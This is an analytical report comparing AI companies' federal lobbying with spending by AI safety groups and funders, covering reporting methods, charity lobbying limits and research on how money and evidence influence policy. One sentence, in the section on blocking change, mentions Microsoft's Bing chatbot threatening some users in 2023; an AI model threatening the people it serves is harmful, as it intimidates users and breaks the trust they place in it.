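SFF is more open to funding policy work. Tallinn's priorities for it include liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres and speed limits on AI development, most of which would need legislation. He also wants to fund AI healthcare and tools that assist human thinking. SFF does not publish a total for its policy work.

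### Civil-rights and public-interest groups

Civil-rights groups have to divide their lobbying among many subjects. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that works on algorithmic bias among other issues, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the OpenSecrets analysis that Truthout republished. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund spent $50,000. OpenSecrets found that groups concerned with AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less.

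ARI spends about $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year on lobbying, depending on whether Legis1 counted ARI's outside firms twice. The Leadership Conference spends more, but it also has to lobby on the rest of its civil-rights agenda, while ARI focuses mostly on AI. A new advocacy group with one generous funder may therefore have more money for a particular AI bill than a much older coalition.

The older groups still take part. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law lobbied in 2025 for the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, and the NAACP has lobbied on the use of AI in housing. Manifund's list covers only AI safety funders, so it does not show how much foundations give to civil-rights groups for such work.

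### Growth from 2023 to 2026

AI safety advocacy in Washington was a tiny field in 2023. ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both began that year and spent a total of $162,000. In 2024 they spent $5 million. The comparison exaggerates their growth because they operated for only part of 2023, but figures from that year are now largely out of date.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $16.3 million in 2023, $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025. Most of the increase was in grants. Spending on its own programmes also grew, from $6.1 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and then to $17.6 million in 2025.

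FLI was briefly far richer. According to ProPublica, it received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021. It then lost more than $210 million on the sale of assets over two years and spent $379 million in 2022. By the end of 2022 it had $11.6 million left, so descriptions of it as a charity with half a billion dollars are years out of date.

Not all of the grantmakers increased their giving steadily either. SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, before the jump to $64 million. Longview more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, the thirteen grantmakers will together give more than three times as much as in 2025.

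The latest tax returns in the table for ARI, METR and the Center for AI Safety cover 2024, before most of this growth, so their current budgets may be much larger. ARI, for example, hired another lobbying firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January 2026.

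## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

Companies with large AI businesses probably spent between 7 and 40 times as much as AI safety groups on lobbying the federal government about AI in 2025. Other comparisons for the same year give a ratio of nearly 100 to 1, or show the safety side spending seven times as much as the companies. The result depends on which organisations are included and whether research funding counts as spending on influence.

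The table gives the main comparisons, in millions of dollars except in the row on lobbyists. Tax returns for the main advocacy groups run only to 2024, so the row on whole budgets also uses the companies' 2024 lobbying spending.

| Comparison | Year | Companies | Non-profits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by a broad set of technology companies, against documented lobbying by four safety groups | 2025 | 109 | 1.13 | 96 to 1 |
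| Lobbying by seven companies, against lobbying by safety groups | 2025 | 81.9 | 1.13 to 2.71 | 30 to 1, up to 72 to 1 |
| Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, against lobbying by safety groups | 2025 | 6.1 | 1.13 to 2.71 | 2 to 1, up to 5 to 1 |
| Pairings of an AI lobbyist with a client | 2025 | 5,016 | 1,094 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Lobbying by six companies, against the whole budgets of two advocacy groups | 2024 | 52.7 | 5.0 | 11 to 1 |
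| Lobbying by seven companies, against AI safety grants | 2025 | 81.9 | 566 | 1 to 7 |

### Reported lobbying

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $81.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Bloomberg Government's total of $109 million covers a broader set of technology companies.

The safety groups' total takes more guesswork. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spends at least $0.9 million a year. The Center for AI Policy reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, according to Legis1. Legis1's running totals for the group are less reliable, since the number of filings falls from nine to eight between the two quarters. Encode reported $50,000 for one quarter, and the American Security Fund paid one firm $30,000 in the third quarter, according to U.S. Senate records. These amounts add up to $1.13 million.

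That is certainly too low, because it includes nothing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A generous estimate includes $1.4 million for ARI, $0.15 million for the Center for AI Policy, and $0.09 million from all three of Encode's known reports. It also includes about $0.5 million for the Action Fund, assuming it paid outside lobbyists as much in 2025 as in 2024, and $0.12 million for the American Security Fund, assuming it paid the same fee every quarter. Assigning all of FLI's reported lobbying to 2025 adds $0.45 million, for a total of $2.71 million.

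Dividing the seven companies' $81.9 million by these two totals gives ratios of 72 to 1 and 30 to 1. But the companies' money also paid for lobbying on tax, trade, privacy and much else. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer interests outside AI, and their $6.1 million is only two to five times what the safety groups spent. That comparison understates the gap, since it leaves out what Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon spent on AI lobbying.

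AI's share of lobbying spending is even harder to isolate for companies outside the technology industry. Lockheed Martin listed AI on the same line of a filing as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter, according to an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout. The company spent $15.7 million on lobbying in 2025, and the filing doesn't show how much of that went to AI. The analysis also compares Lockheed and Microsoft with two civil-rights groups, and the gap depends heavily on which pair is chosen. Microsoft spent about six times as much as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, while Lockheed spent 314 times as much as the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund.

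Non-profit filings mix subjects too. The American Security Fund's report for the third quarter of 2025 lists the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on sexual deepfakes alongside bills on chip security. Most of the listed bills had expired with the previous Congress. A comparison that counts all of a company's lobbying should arguably count all of the civil-rights groups' lobbying too. Adding the two groups that OpenSecrets names raises the generous non-profit total to $4.56 million and lowers the ratio to 18 to 1.

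### Numbers of lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady counted 4.6 corporate pairings of lobbyists and clients for every non-corporate one in 2025. This ratio is much lower than most of the spending ratios, partly because the non-corporate clients include universities and unions as well as groups that want AI regulation. Corporate interests are also more concentrated at the top, accounting for all of the 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists and 91 of the top 100.

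The gap is wider when AI companies are compared directly with safety groups. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia together had 239 AI lobbyists in 2025. The Center for AI Policy had three, Encode had two and the American Security Fund had one, so the companies had about 40 times as many as the three groups combined. Including the lobbyists employed by ARI and the Action Fund would reduce the ratio.

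Headcounts also don't reflect differences in spending per lobbyist. The Center for AI Policy spent about $26,000 per lobbyist in the first quarter of 2025. Meta spent about $83,000 per lobbyist in the first quarter of 2026, based on Fortune's (2026) count of 86 lobbyists.

Someone on a large lobbying team will probably notice when a bill changes, while a group with three lobbyists can easily overlook a clause on AI in a long spending bill. Spending totals don't show this advantage. Fortune found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

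### Whole budgets

ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $5 million in total in 2024. Six of the seven companies spent about $52.7 million on federal lobbying that year, about 11 times as much. The table of company spending has no 2024 figure for Amazon. If the $8.6 million that FLI spent on its own programmes is added to the $5 million, the companies spent about 4 times as much.

These ratios compare all of the non-profits' spending with only the companies' spending on lobbying. The companies do not publish a total for their own policy research, advertising and gifts to think tanks, so nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for them. The non-profit figures also leave out think tanks such as CSET.

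In 2024, ARI spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, and the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists about $0.5 million. The six companies spent 28 times as much on lobbying as these two advocacy groups' combined $1.86 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent only about $2.5 million on lobbying that year, half of the two groups' combined budgets. Someone could therefore use correct figures to claim that AI safety advocates outspent the leading AI labs two to one in 2024, but the claim would compare the groups' entire budgets with the labs' lobbying alone.

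### Grants compared with lobbying

The gap seems to disappear when the comparison uses grants. The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million for AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times what the seven companies spent on lobbying and more than 90 times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent.

This comparison is the most misleading because most of the grant money pays for technical research and for training people to do it. If a grant pays METR to test a model, the corporate equivalent is an OpenAI safety researcher's salary, not a lobbyist's fee. Some of the money also supports work outside the United States. The Astralis Foundation, for example, concentrates on Asia and Europe.

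Removing technical research from the funders' $566 million still doesn't make the total comparable with lobbying spending, because most policy grants pay for studies, fellowships and conferences. About 14% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 money went to everything other than technical research, including policy. The same share of the $566 million would be $79 million, almost exactly the seven companies' lobbying total. The generous estimate of the safety groups' lobbying is $2.71 million, less than 0.5% of the $566 million.

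The grants still matter because they pay for experts whom legislators call and research that lobbyists cite. Companies pay for similar work, and neither the grants nor this company spending appears in lobbying reports. A fair comparison of this work would need the companies' spending on safety and policy research, which they do not report separately.

### Different definitions of lobbying

Employers can calculate their federal lobbying totals in three ways, which the U.S. House of Representatives' guidance calls Methods A, B and C. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Method B lets charities report the figure they calculate for the tax authorities, and Method C does the same for companies and trade associations. An employer that chooses Method B or C must use it for the whole calendar year.

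The difference matters most for state lobbying and for meetings with the executive branch. Totals under both tax methods can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, which Method A leaves out, and the House guidance forbids filers to subtract them. But Method C covers far fewer executive officials, according to a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes to the Method of Calculating* (2010).

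Nvidia appears to use Method C and Anthropic Method A, judging by Infobae's account of their filings. The under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls is a covered official under Method A but probably not under Method C, so Anthropic would have to include the cost of lobbying that official about chip sales to China, while Nvidia might not. Anthropic's lobbyists did meet Commerce Department officials in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. However, Nvidia's total may include lobbying in state capitals that Anthropic's leaves out.

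Nvidia accounts for only 6% of the seven companies' total, so its choice of method cannot change the overall ratio much. The choice matters more when comparing the AI companies with each other, or one company with one charity. A charity that uses Method B may include a campaign in Sacramento in its federal total but leave out meetings with federal officials about a proposed rule.

The figures are rough even when two employers use the same method. The House guidance allows an organisation that lobbies from its Washington office to report that office's whole budget instead of working out how much time each person spent lobbying. A company that does this may include some research and administration costs that another company would leave out.

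### Counting the same fees twice

Under the House guidance, an employer's reported lobbying total already includes the fees it pays outside firms, so it should be larger than the fees those firms report. Adding the firms' reports to the employer's own counts those fees twice. This probably inflated some published totals for Nvidia and Anthropic, and it can distort totals for non-profits too.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund shows how much difference double counting can make. It is federally registered as an employer of lobbyists, and its tax return shows that it paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024. If all of that paid for federal lobbying, the Fund's own lobbying reports should already include it, along with the cost of its employees' lobbying. Adding the outside firms' reports would count the $501,237 twice.

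The mistake would be hard to spot from the budget alone. Twice the outside fees is about $1 million, or 42% of the $2.39 million that Siviq lists as the Action Fund's spending for the year, which is a plausible share for an advocacy group. But to reach that total, the Action Fund would have had to spend another $501,000 on lobbying by its own staff. Its staff costs were only about $600,000, so its four employees would have had to spend more than four-fifths of their time lobbying. The true total was probably well below $1 million, and may even have been below $501,237 if some of the fees paid for lobbying in California.

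The safest rule is to use employers' own reports where they exist and outside firms' reports only where they do not. Some clients have no lobbyists of their own, so the outside firm's report is the only record. The total therefore includes the $30,000 that Allegiance Strategies reported from the American Security Fund. Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for AI lobbying consists entirely of outside firms' income, so adding it to the companies' own totals would count many fees twice.

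Trade association dues can also be counted twice. A company must ask each association how much of its dues goes to lobbying and include that amount in its own lobbying total, but the association also reports spending that money. Issue One's total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026 combines eleven companies with their main trade associations, so it probably counts some dues twice. The seven-company total used here excludes the associations.

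Missing reports cause the opposite error, an undercount. One additional filing raised Issue One's total for that half-year by $740,000, more than most of the safety groups spend on lobbying in a year. From 2016 to 2025, Congress referred 12,391 cases to the Justice Department for failure to file reports, according to GAO.

### How much a charity may lobby

A charity can't close the gap by moving its research budget into lobbying, because tax law limits how much it can lobby. The default rule bars "substantial" lobbying but sets no exact threshold. Most public charities can instead opt for a formula in section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a ceiling based on most of what they spend on their missions.

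The Center for AI Safety spent about $7.16 million in 2024. If all of it qualified, the ceiling would be as follows.

| Part of the charity's spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5.66 million | 5% | $283,000 |
| Total | | $508,000 |

The charity could therefore spend up to about 7% of its budget on lobbying. It could spend no more than a quarter of that ceiling, or $127,000, on appeals asking the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its ceiling pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the ceiling by more than half over four years.

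A charity's lobbying limit stops rising at $1 million, which it reaches when its qualifying spending is $17 million. The limit is therefore a smaller share of a large charity's budget than of a small one's. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, so $1 million would be about 2% of its budget. A charity that spends $500,000 a year may use 20% of that for lobbying.

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, METR and FLI together spent about $32.8 million. If all three had used the formula, they could have spent at most about $2.1 million on lobbying. Even at that limit, the six companies would have outspent them 25 to 1.

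Charities can do more than these ceilings suggest, because much of a think tank's work doesn't count as lobbying for tax purposes. Treasury regulations exempt nonpartisan analysis, study or research, even when it takes a side. A think tank can publish a paper concluding that Congress should reject a particular bill, as long as the paper sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The think tank must not distribute the paper only to people who already agree, and the paper must not directly urge readers to contact their representatives.

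If the think tank later attaches the paper to a campaign that tells people to call their senators, some of the cost of the research may count as lobbying. Technical advice to a legislature is also exempt, but only if a committee or other official body asks for it in writing, so an informal request from one senator's office is not enough.

### What foundations may fund

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter lobbying limits than the charities they support. They cannot use the 501(h) formula. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it does not correct the mistake. It also may not give a grant earmarked for lobbying.

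A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. The simplest way is a general support grant, which the charity can spend as it likes within its own lobbying limit. The foundation can also fund a particular project, up to the cost of its non-lobbying parts. If a think tank plans a $500,000 project on AI liability and expects to spend $100,000 of it on lobbying, the foundation may give up to $400,000.

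A private foundation may also fund research by a 501(c)(4) organisation, but it must monitor how the organisation spends the money and cannot pay for its lobbying. A wealthy person who gives directly to such an organisation isn't bound by these rules but gets no charitable deduction. Companies can't deduct their lobbying costs as business expenses either, so they have no tax advantage here.

Some funders on Manifund's list are not American private foundations. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors on where to give, and Macroscopic is Swiss. Some of the $566 million could therefore legally pay for lobbying in the United States, but the published totals do not show how much.

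### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate should count only federal lobbying on AI, and the main unknown is how much of the large companies' lobbying concerns AI. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $70.9 million on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $11 million, and it seems fair to count all of it as AI lobbying, though some concerned other subjects.

Lobbyist counts suggest an upper limit on the share of the four large companies' lobbying spending that goes to AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found 55 AI lobbyists at Meta and 45 at Google in 2025, while Fortune counted 86 at Meta and 88 at Alphabet on all subjects in early 2026. Between half and two-thirds of these two companies' lobbyists therefore mentioned AI at least once. Because most of them also worked on other issues, half of the four companies' spending is a high estimate of the AI share. One-tenth is a low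 estimate, although the filings do not rule out a smaller share.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of the four large companies' lobbying | 10% | 50% |
| Companies' AI lobbying | $18.1 million | $46.5 million |
| Safety groups' lobbying | $2.71 million | $1.13 million |
| Ratio | 7 to 1 | 41 to 1 |

The high end is less likely than the low end, because it assumes that the Action Fund and FLI spent nothing on lobbying in 2025. Taking the midpoint of each assumption gives a ratio of about 17 to 1. These figures leave out state lobbying, election spending, and companies such as Lockheed that lobby on AI among many other things.

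They also count Anthropic on the companies' side, even though it has lobbied for some of the same safety rules as the non-profits. Moving its $3.13 million to the other side reduces the range to between about 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. This overcorrects, because Anthropic also lobbies for its own commercial interests.

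## How do money and evidence influence a law?

Money helps an organisation get attention and meetings, but the better-funded side wins policy disputes less reliably than most people expect. Evidence seems to help most when someone in government already wants to use it.

Before a bill can become law, officials have to recognise a problem, someone has to draft the text, and at least one legislator has to spend time promoting it. Opponents can stop it at any of these points. If it passes, an agency may still have to write the detailed rules. Lobbyists and researchers work at every stage, but money has more influence at some stages than at others.

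### Getting an issue on the agenda

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in nine. Only four experts named donations and gifts as important at the time.

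The experts described several ways companies decide what officials talk about. Companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, and they hold workshops on which harms matter most. They also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which can become the starting point for a law. One researcher in AI ethics complained that the focus on generated text and images draws attention away from AI in policing and warfare. Research organisations try to set the agenda too, and the Center for AI Safety did so in 2023 at very little cost with a one-sentence statement about extinction.

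These interviews, held in January and February 2024, show what experts believed, not how often each method worked. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, which compete with companies for officials' attention, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, also a think tank. Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though they worried that it might.

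*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar methods in news articles about large international AI events. It found 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source for what companies try, but they include only what journalists noticed and rarely show whether an attempt succeeded.

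Better evidence that money buys attention comes from outside AI. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that issues received more attention from government and the press when the sides fighting over them had more resources. The correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that money helped somewhat, although well-funded groups may also choose issues that are already prominent.

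### Getting a meeting

It is hard to tell whether donations buy meetings, because donors tend to give to politicians who agree with them and might have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had given money to political campaigns, to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. E-mails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these members as donors, while otherwise identical e-mails to the other 127 described them as constituents.

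A member of Congress or a chief of staff came to the meeting in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations, compared with 2.4% of the others. For senior staff of any kind, including legislative directors, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The word "donors" mainly affected who attended, since offices that saw it were not clearly more likely to grant a meeting at all (48% against 43%).

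The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the 12.5% is only eight offices and the 2.4% is only three. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. On the other hand, the e-mails never said that anyone had given money to the legislator they were sent to. A large donor who knows the legislator personally probably gets at least as much special treatment.

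The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine of the representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

Companies also have access to government through former officials and political allies. In the Baumgartner study, the average business had about one lobbyist who had recently been a senior official or congressional aide, more than three times as many as the average citizen group. Businesses were also more than twice as likely as citizen groups to have an ally among party leaders or in the White House, though citizen groups had more allies among ordinary members of Congress. One of Wei and colleagues' experts pointed to a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives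 at Schumer's first forum on AI.

Think tanks that give no money to candidates also get meetings with legislators, whose offices often call them first, so donations alone don't explain access.

### Supplying text and analysis

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. This help can be policy analysis, a draft amendment, a speech, or news of how other members plan to vote.

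The theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with their own supporters. This had puzzled political scientists for decades, because someone trying to buy or win over votes should concentrate on the undecided. The low price of votes was also puzzling. According to one study that Hall and Deardorff discuss, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180.

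A legislator cares about many issues but has too few staff to pursue them all. Hall and Deardorff model this as a limited budget of effort, which the legislator divides between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. In their model, the lobbyist enlarges that budget without changing the legislator's preferences, whereas most theories of lobbying assume that the lobbyist changes those preferences.

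Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it a finished speech on AI that would have taken the staff ten hours to write, so the office now has the equivalent of 110 hours. If its priorities stay the same, it will spend 22 of them on AI and 88 on other issues, which means AI gets only two of the ten extra hours. An office that already spends 60 hours on AI would put six of the extra hours into it, which is why lobbyists favour their strongest allies.

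Lobbyists can reduce this leakage by giving help that the office can use only by doing work of its own. An idea for an amendment, for example, is no use until someone on the staff develops it and finds votes for it. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour that the office spends on AI, the original 20 hours become 40. The office may then decide that AI is a good use of its time and move another ten hours to it. The lobbyist matches those too, so AI gets 60 hours of work in total, while the legislator's other issues lose ten.

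According to the theory, lobbyists should also ignore opponents and favour committee chairs and party leaders, who can get more done with the same help. They should try to change a legislator's mind only when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Hall and Deardorff think these three conditions rarely occur together.

A think tank with no money for campaigns can still supply analysis, and legislators may trust it more than a company's because the think tank has less to gain. But analysis also costs money, and an organisation with 80 lobbyists can help far more offices, and for longer, than one with three. Hall and Deardorff point out that this can pull legislators' effort towards the interests of rich groups without any corruption, because each legislator is only accepting help with something they already wanted to do.

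Their paper presents a theory and supports it by showing that it explains earlier findings well. It lists eleven predictions for other researchers to test, but does not estimate how much a given amount of help changes a law.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators who do not understand a new technology turn to the companies that make it, and that those companies then shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts than have legislatures write special laws for AI.

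The experts in Wei and colleagues' study mostly feared the opposite result, in which companies use their influence to get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it hardly mattered when training a model can cost a billion dollars. If research organisations can supply the missing expertise, lawmakers will depend less on industry. That answers part of Dickinson's argument, but not the claim that nobody can predict a technology well enough to write detailed rules for it.

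### Blocking change

Stopping a law is easier than passing one. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues and found that policy had not changed at all on about 70% of them after two years, and on about 60% after four.

Money also helped the side defending existing policy more than the side seeking change. The researchers estimated each side's chance of success after two years, holding other factors constant. A side defending existing policy had a 76% chance if it was poor compared with its opponents and a 94% chance if it was rich. For a side seeking change, the chances were 17% and 32%, so even a rich campaign for a new law was unlikely to succeed within two years.

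The president's position mattered more than either side's money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of success when the administration was not pushing for change and a 29% chance when it was.

These results suggest that the same lobbying budget is more effective in some disputes over AI than in others. A company that opposes a state safety bill only has to preserve the status quo, but one that wants Congress to preempt state laws needs a new law, so advocates of regulation have the easier task there.

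A demand for more evidence can also block a law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but object to making lawmakers wait for proof of harm. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands to delay regulation for years. In AI, companies hold much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. If only disclosure would supply proof of harm, a legislature that waits for that proof before requiring disclosure may never act.

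Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with laws that produce evidence. Some of their opponents have no commercial interest in delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past data to check them against. The two camps disagree more about costly restrictions than about disclosure. If the danger turns out to be small, a rule that makes companies report incidents does little harm, whereas a ban on certain models could do a great deal of harm.

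### Does the richer side win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* is the largest study of this question. According to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff about issues from 1999 to 2002 and reviewed 20,000 lobbying reports. The team recorded who was on each side, what they spent on lobbying and campaigns, how many former officials they employed, and who got what they wanted.

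Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. For individual organisations, no correlation between a resource and success reached 0.10. UNC Endeavors reports that the team found no correlation between money and winning, which slightly overstates the finding. Businesses did a little better than other groups, and so did organisations that employed more former officials.

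The link is weak mainly because rich groups usually face other rich groups. Drug companies and hospitals may be on opposite sides of a health bill, and each side also includes some poor organisations. One of the 98 issues was a proposal to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. It set the American drug industry's main trade association against ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies on this issue and the drug companies had few, so the gap in resources between the two sides was much smaller than the gap between the two organisations.

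One side was much richer than the other in only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side won six of the seven in which it defended existing policy, and five of the twelve in which it wanted change. These cases are few, but they are the ones most like AI safety, where companies far outspend safety groups on lobbying. The gap is smaller when a company such as Anthropic sides with the safety groups.

Other research finds that money and business matter more. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the study of the 98 issues with one by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy outcomes with the positions of leading interest groups and industries on over 2,000 opinion-poll questions. The groups' positions predicted the outcomes much better than public opinion did.

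Both results can be true because Gilens and Page compared organised groups with the public, while Baumgartner's team compared them with each other. Powerful groups could usually get their way against an inattentive public and still cancel out one another's influence when they disagree.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, whose work includes *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied a later stage, when federal agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments. According to a summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), they found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses influence the final rules more than other commenters do. One reason may be that few people outside the industry follow the details of a technical rule, so the companies may face no organised opponent, which was unusual among the 98 issues.

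The studies also differ in what they count as success. Kalla and Broockman measured who came to a meeting, the Yackees examined changes to a rule, and Baumgartner's team asked whether policy moved in the direction a group wanted. A company could get a meeting and a helpful exemption in the rule but still not get the law it wanted.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying makes allies work harder but changes few votes, so studies that look only at votes will miss much of its effect. Groups may also spend most where they expect to lose, which would make their money seem useless even if it helped.

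Studies of active lobbying campaigns cannot measure the value of keeping an issue from being raised. The subjects lobbyists work on differ from those that matter most to the public, and the data do not record a loss for a group that nobody can afford to represent.

The study's four years may also have been too short. In response to the book, the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that policy had changed on more issues after four years than after two, and that the success rate might have passed 50% if the study had run longer. In its view, groups succeed by staying around until an opportunity comes. This favours organisations with secure funding, including companies, over those that depend on an annual grant. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the same 98 issues to see whether the winners are still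 winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups.

### Who supplies evidence on AI rules?

Companies know more about their AI systems than anyone else, but Tran and colleagues found that companies' comments to federal agencies cite less evidence than those from most other organisations. The team collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to find every source the comments cited.

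Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. The table compares each type of commenter with businesses. The last column is calculated from the study's estimates.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
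| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |

The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited more than three times as many, though the study's text and chart give slightly different ratios. Businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than businesses did, so some companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

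A comment with many citations is not necessarily accurate or independent. About 56% of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made more than half of these self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. The study would probably count a company's technical report on its own model as a website, even though the report may be more informative to an agency than ten academic articles. The business category covers firms of every kind, so the figures do not describe frontier AI developers in particular.

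The sample leaves out most of the public. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages, most of which came from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns.

More importantly, the study measures the evidence agencies received, not its effect. Many of the 40 proposals and requests never led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments.

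Research outside AI policy is mixed on how agencies use evidence. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often mention a comment to protect the rule in court and then reject what it asks for. Well-resourced groups received many of these refusals. A research organisation therefore cannot assume that its comment had any influence just because a final rule cites it.

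### Influence without a large lobbying budget

Some of the most direct routes into a law depend on expertise more than money, which suits research organisations.

Testimony is the most visible way to present evidence to lawmakers. A committee invites a witness, who answers questions in public and leaves a permanent record. CSET's appearances before Congress in 2025 show that the committees wanted its expertise, but they don't show that its testimony changed a bill. Committees often choose witnesses who will support the chair's existing position, as the subsidy theory predicts.

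Companies also testify at hearings. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about one hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that served the company. A legislator without an independent expert to consult would struggle to separate the two.

Outsiders have more control over a law when they draft it than when they testify about it. A model bill saves a legislator's staff weeks of work, and later negotiations usually start from its wording. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Researchers' work on an official text is better documented for the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair, but we cannot tell from his title which sentences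 would have been different without GovAI.

Fellowships and secondments, such as GovAI's secondments to the British government, put an expert inside the government for months or years. The expert can correct a mistake in a draft before anyone outside sees it, but can also unintentionally bring in an employer's or funder's assumptions.

Industry also uses this route. Wei and colleagues' experts said companies help pay for government posts that have no public funding, including jobs for people with technical training. The former staffer thought more technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that technical staff prevent bad laws, or that they share the industry's view of which laws are bad.

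Officials sometimes adopt a technical finding almost directly. One of the 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* was sulphur in petrol. A new report showed that removing sulphur would cut harmful emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning car engines. Environmental groups and car makers both supported the change, and the oil refineries that opposed it had trouble disputing the science. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the rule at the end of the Clinton administration, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel.

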